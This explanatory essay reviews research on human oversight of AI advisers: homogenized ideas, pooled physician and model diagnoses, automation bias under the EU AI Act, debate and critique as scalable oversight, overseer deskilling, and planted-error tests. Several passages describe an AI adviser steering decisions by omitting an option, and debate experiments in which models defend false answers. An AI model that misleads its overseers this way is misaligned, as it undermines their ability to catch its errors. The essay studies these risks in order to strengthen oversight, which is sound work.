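Terwiesch and colleagues also tested ways of making AI ideas more varied. They used software to convert each idea into numbers that represent its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two ideas were. The score below is one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety. GPT-4o is a model from 2024.

| Source of the ideas | Variety score |
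|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, asked to draft ideas and then vary them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, asked for 100 ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each new session | 0.452 |

The last row most closely resembles many experts consulting the same model. In a long list, the model can avoid repeating itself, but in a new session it has no record of what it suggested to others. Real experts would word their questions differently, which should add some variety. Still, the result suggests that five doctors who each ask for the most likely diagnosis will get less variety than one doctor who asks for a long list.

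Giving GPT-4o a different persona each time, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, made its ideas almost as varied as the students'. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt did very little, so variation in the prompt probably has to be relevant to the task. Telling the model to make its ideas bolder backfired, because many of them then involved scents.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) applied the same remedy to Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by giving writers plot ideas from varied AI personas. It concluded that stories become alike because writers receive similar suggestions, not because working with AI inevitably makes people think alike.

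Pooling models from four companies worked about as well as using personas, and the difference between the pool and the students was not statistically significant. But GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied of the four, scored 0.756 alone, so pooling is mainly a safeguard against choosing a repetitive model, such as o3-mini, which repeatedly suggested desk organisers in the study.

Other work gives less reason to rely on several models. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that different models' solutions still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If so, a second model may become less useful as a check on the first even as both improve.

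Generating more ideas also helps, but only up to a point. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the typical student idea had a closer match among them, but some student ideas still had nothing similar. This approach is also less practical for doctors, who can't investigate 1,000 diagnoses the way a product company can sort through 1,000 ideas.

### Whether AI narrows science

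Scientists could also converge on the same topics if many of them asked the same model what to study. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model to propose a research direction, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The study doesn't show whether different scientists received the same proposals.

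*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* is the largest study of what scientists work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used software to identify the 310,957 papers that applied AI and to place every paper on a map of topics. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper.

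By this measure, research that used AI covered 4.63% less ground than other research. Papers citing the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers were concentrating on popular problems without building on each other's work. Individual scientists still had good reason to use AI, because those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't.

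This is weak evidence that AI suggestions narrow scientists' thinking. Most of the AI papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images, which don't propose hypotheses. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clustered where data was plentiful, which is a different cause of narrowing from scientists all reading the same list of suggestions. They also acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole.

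Scientists may already have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey doesn't show how varied the hypotheses were. But if laboratories can test only a fraction of their ideas, it matters more which ones they choose, and ten laboratories that let the same model rank their backlogs might all start with the same experiment.

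### Pooling separate diagnoses

A group can benefit from a model without its members reading the model's answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' and models' diagnoses by calculation. They used 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had already entered for 2,133 vignettes on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases. They then asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

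Because doctors and models may use different names for the same disease, software first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis received one point for being first on a list, half a point for being second, a third of a point for being third, and so on. Lists from sources that were more accurate on a separate set of cases counted for more. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the combined list.

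For example, suppose two doctors and a model each name two diagnoses for the woman with appendicitis, and all three sources count equally. One doctor puts kidney infection first, the other an ovarian cyst and the model gastroenteritis, but all three put appendicitis second. Appendicitis gets half a point from each, for a total of 1.5, while each of the other diagnoses gets 1. The group ranks appendicitis first, although none of its members did, because each made a different wrong first choice.

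Groups that combined physicians and models did best. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, and adding a single physician to them improved the results further.

Physicians could help because they and the models often missed different diagnoses. An individual physician's list omitted the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models' lists omitted it in 34% to 54%. When a model missed it, a physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. For the best model, the figures imply the following results per 100 cases:

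| | Model listed the right diagnosis | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician listed it | 41 | 10 |
| Physician missed it | 25 | 24 |

Together, the two lists covered 76 cases, compared with 66 for the model alone and 51 for the physician alone. Both missed 24 cases, but would have missed only about 17 if their misses had been independent, so some cases were hard for both. Still, the models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a physician added variety that another model could not fully replace.

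The physicians had not seen the models' answers, so the benefit may disappear if doctors consult a model first. In the appendicitis example, suppose both doctors read the model's list and move gastroenteritis to the top of their own, with appendicitis second. Gastroenteritis then gets 3 points and appendicitis 1.5, which looks like agreement but counts the model's mistake three times.

Zöller and colleagues suggest that their results are an upper limit on what pooling would achieve in a clinic, since the platform may have left out many of the common, straightforward cases that doctors see. The study also used old models, and the best of them improved least when physicians were added. Today's much stronger models may therefore gain less from adding physicians.

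### Using a second person to settle disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way of combining separate judgments. A person and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them.

The researchers simulated this procedure with existing data from ten sets of decisions, including dermatologists' diagnoses of skin cancer. On average, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice directly. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, a person who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person chose the right answer 71% of the time.

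When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. It still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so some of the benefit came from extra human work.

The earlier example of a doctor who is right about 70 of 100 patients and a model that is right about 80 shows why independence matters here. If a second doctor of the same ability settles disagreements between two possible diagnoses, and all their errors are independent, then

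**P(correct) = (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826**

The three terms cover cases where the first doctor and the model are both right, where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with her, and where only the model is right and the second doctor agrees with it. The result is higher than the 78.7% the first doctor reached by choosing when to take the model's advice.

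Now suppose both doctors see the model's answer first and each copies it half the time. Each doctor's own accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the accuracy of the procedure falls from 82.6% to 80.7%. A hospital that measured only individual doctors' accuracy would miss this decline.

However, using the same AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices in China to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had an AI's help during training shared more mistakes than those who had it while diagnosing. In a second experiment, AI help with earlier diagnoses reduced the mistakes novices shared when they later worked without it. This could happen if beginners share a misconception that the AI corrects.

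These were beginners using an AI that reads scans, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors using a language model. Huang and colleagues found that doctors reach similar accuracy with PULSE, but this doesn't settle the question either, because two doctors can each be right 60% of the time and still make different mistakes. Researchers would need to pool the diagnosis lists from doctors who had consulted the same model and count how often none of the lists included the right diagnosis.

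## Human oversight of AI advisers

People may make good decisions by accepting everything a reliable AI model suggests, but they can't oversee the model that way, because an overseer has to notice when its advice is wrong. A doctor often has to both use the advice and oversee the model. She may also have to judge the advice from the model's own account of the case, such as its summary of a long medical record.

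Whoever writes a list of options can steer a decision by leaving one out, without writing anything false, and omissions are especially hard to notice. Suppose a model tells a doctor that a young woman's abdominal pain could come from gastroenteritis, a kidney infection or an ovarian cyst, and gives accurate reasons for each. The doctor could check every sentence and find no mistake, but she will notice that appendicitis is missing only if she thinks of it herself.

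Fact-checking doesn't solve this problem. Jain and colleagues had people rate the accuracy of single sentences, partly because the right answer was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole response. That method can catch false statements but not omissions. The students in Berlin whose checklists omitted the correct diagnosis became more confident anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports, from small or non-randomised studies, that people reading medical images became much less accurate when an AI had missed a cancer.

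### How better results can hide weaker oversight

Counting the errors that reach patients can mislead a hospital about how well its oversight works. The invented figures below, for 1,000 decisions, show why.

| | Times the adviser is wrong | Share the overseer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| New model | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| New model, overseer as alert as before | 20 | 60% | 8 |

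With the new model, uncaught errors fall from 20 to 16, and the hospital reports an improvement. But the overseer now catches only 4 errors instead of 30. If she had stayed as alert as before, half as many would have gotten through. If an update later makes the model wrong 50 times again, 40 errors will get through, twice as many as at the start.

Checking a better model less carefully can be reasonable, since each check is less likely to find an error. But a hospital has to measure its overseers' *catch rate*, the share of the model's errors they notice, to tell whether they have good reason to trust the model or have stopped looking.

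The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because the hospital must also count the errors that nobody caught, and some of those never come to light. A good adviser also makes few errors, which makes the estimate imprecise. If an overseer catches 4 out of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The hospital also needs to know how often she rejects good advice, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.

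### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The Act singles out systems that, like AI advisers, provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

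The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The law firm Cooley says the amending law came into force on 27 July. High-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and border control must now comply from 2 December 2027. The law firm Reed Smith gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices. Another firm, CMS, attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

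Knowing about automation bias may not protect people from it. Flawed advice still misled physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on evaluating a model's answers.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. It comes closest to requiring independent judgments in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

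### Critiques and debates as help for the overseer

AI safety researchers have studied a harder version of the overseer's problem, in which people must supervise a system that knows more than they do. They call this *scalable oversight*. One proposal is to have a model write critiques that point out mistakes in an answer. In another, called debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

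The early results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not see. A 2024 study found that debate without hidden information had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, did better than individual people in 2024, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

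An experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging, because people who questioned a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

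Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, giving 192 people four questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first answered alone, then questioned a model they knew was usually right. They got 55% right alone and 71% with the model, but would have got 75% by accepting the answers it gave when asked directly.

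The model answered exactly one of each person's questions wrongly, so the results can be used to estimate how often people caught its errors. People finally answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Their questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors (40 of 192).

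Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%). In a second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong, so overseers evidently need more than time and a search engine.

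The newest large experiment on debate is more positive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several versions of the task. In the basic version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements about a scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, in three short turns. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Other participants questioned a single adviser, which the researchers assigned to defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

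| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements with debate were statistically significant, but a single judge who read a debate still did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had also made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, which left plenty of room for improvement. A real adviser would usually be right more often than the one in the study. The gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance.

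The votes combined judgments that people had made separately. When people discussed a debate after judging it, their accuracy barely changed (from 63.0% to 62.2%). This supports collecting independent judgments before anyone tries to reach agreement.

Replacing the human judge with a model had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of claims about COVID-19 correctly after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Debate may also help less as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but overseers succeeded less often in every game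 as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

A critique can also shape how people judge the work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small pilot in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A pilot with one paper and four people is weak evidence, but agreement like this could come from the shared critique rather than the paper's merits.

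### When experts disagree about the right answer

The experiments above used questions with known answers. In many fields, experts disagree about what good advice looks like, so an overseer can't check the adviser against a settled answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) studies one such field, AI safety research, and measures whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

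Ten researchers scored 135 proposals. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements, the figure rose to 68% for judgments they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

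Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, agreed 60% of the time. None of the other leading models did clearly better than chance. Some errors came from how the researchers presented the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they tested this on only 18 pairs.

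A research manager who relied on such a model would get weak advice and have little to check it against. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than the success of the research, so a model could score lower for preferring a proposal that would have worked better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, so the test can't show whether the researchers would have noticed that a better idea was missing.

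### Whether overseers lose their own skill

An overseer can notice an omission only if she can do some of the work herself. Regular use of AI might gradually weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting polyps. The doctors then used it for some colonoscopies but not others.

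The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after that change. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A change in patients or workload, rather than lost skill, could explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies at these centres rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Such a change could also explain why doctors with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),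 Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In a published reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skill rather than just losing it. A doctor who gets less practice at spotting polyps might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this shift becomes unsafe if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

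A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
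|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate without AI was about the same at the end as at the start. The experienced doctors could have lost a little skill, but the trial's results suggest that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

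The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but that would not help a hospital that uses it continuously. Both studies measured how well doctors spot things on a screen, so neither shows whether doctors who often ask a model for diagnoses become worse at coming up with their own.

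### When human review adds errors

The case for human review assumes that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good advice that the overseer wrongly rejects. If each error she catches leads to a right decision and each wrongful rejection to a wrong one, review improves accuracy only when

**e × c > (1 − e) × f**

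With the old model in the invented example, the overseer caught 30 errors, so she could wrongly reject up to 30 of the 950 good recommendations, or about 3%, before her review did more harm than good. With the new model she catches 4 errors, so the limit falls to 4 of 980, or 0.4%. If she wrongly rejects 1% of the good recommendations, she adds about 10 errors and removes 4, so patients would be better off without her review.

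This objection becomes stronger as models improve. MAI-DxO was far ahead of generalists on hard cases, and a generalist who reviewed every diagnosis from a system with such a lead could easily make the results worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which people read mammograms with AI support. This reduced the reading workload by 44% compared with standard reading by two people and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

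One answer to the objection is to send people only the cases where they are likely to help. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences. Their AI judged 87.7% correctly, while single human raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the human raters search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

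This method works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. It does not catch confident mistakes, or a model that has stopped working well without anyone noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rate the one with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. A hospital therefore needs people to check some of the confident answers, even if they no longer approve every decision.

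### Practices for overseers and the evidence for them

In the table, "moderate" means controlled experiments or large data sets support a practice, but trials in routine work are lacking. "Weak" means the evidence is limited or indirect.

| Practice | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the advice | Moderate for less copying, weak for better decisions | People copy fewer mistakes but may also reject more good advice |
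| Obtain separate assessments and combine them | Moderate | Pooled answers did best in a large medical data set and in the debate experiment |
| Plant known errors | Weak | Shows which errors people notice, but not whether testing keeps them alert |
| Measure the catch rate | Sound in principle, untested | Overall accuracy can't replace it, but no study here shows that measuring it improves decisions |
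| Use a different model as critic | Weak | Varied panels of models did better, but models share many mistakes |
| Practise with the AI switched off | Untested | The evidence that skill declines is itself mixed |

If an overseer records her view before seeing the AI's advice, the hospital can check whether she was right to change her mind, even if recording it doesn't improve her decisions. The experiment with photographs of meals found less copying of the AI but no overall gain. The GPT-4 trial found no clear difference between seeing the AI's advice before forming a view and seeing it afterward.

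The evidence is better for having the expert and the model make separate assessments, as long as neither sees the other's answer before finishing. But the medical evidence comes from pooling answers to written cases, so the grade would rise if a hospital got similar results with real patients.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows how to test overseers with planted errors. Twelve experts in Taiwan scored teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which produced 26 valid planted errors. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

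Experts then rated how much they agreed with each AI score. A randomly chosen planted error had a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts couldn't tell them apart. The unaltered advice also reduced the experts' average scoring error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that people could verify from the video, and they had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores. Real errors can be subtler and much rarer, so overseers would probably find them harder to notice.

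A hospital could run a similar test on past cases with known diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk. It could plant an omission by deleting the right diagnosis from a model's list. If overseers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 45% and 74%, which is a far more useful estimate than a handful of natural errors can give. The test should also include unaltered advice to measure how often overseers reject good answers.

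An AI critic from a different company might notice mistakes that the adviser's own model would repeat. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels that mixed several models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also played different personas, which may explain some of their gain. No one in the study used the panels for help. In the medical pooling study, the models tended to agree with one another even when they were wrong.

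Applying these practices to engineering, public policy or AI safety research mostly means extrapolating from medicine and online experiments. Doctors often learn the right diagnosis later, from a biopsy or from how the patient responds to treatment, and a hospital can use those cases to test its overseers. An official who asks a model for policy options may never find out whether it left out a better one. In such fields an organisation can still plant clear mistakes, such as a reversed figure or a missing legal requirement, and count how many people notice. People who catch those mistakes may still fail to recognise poor judgment, which even the researchers who scored the *TASTE* proposals often disagreed about.
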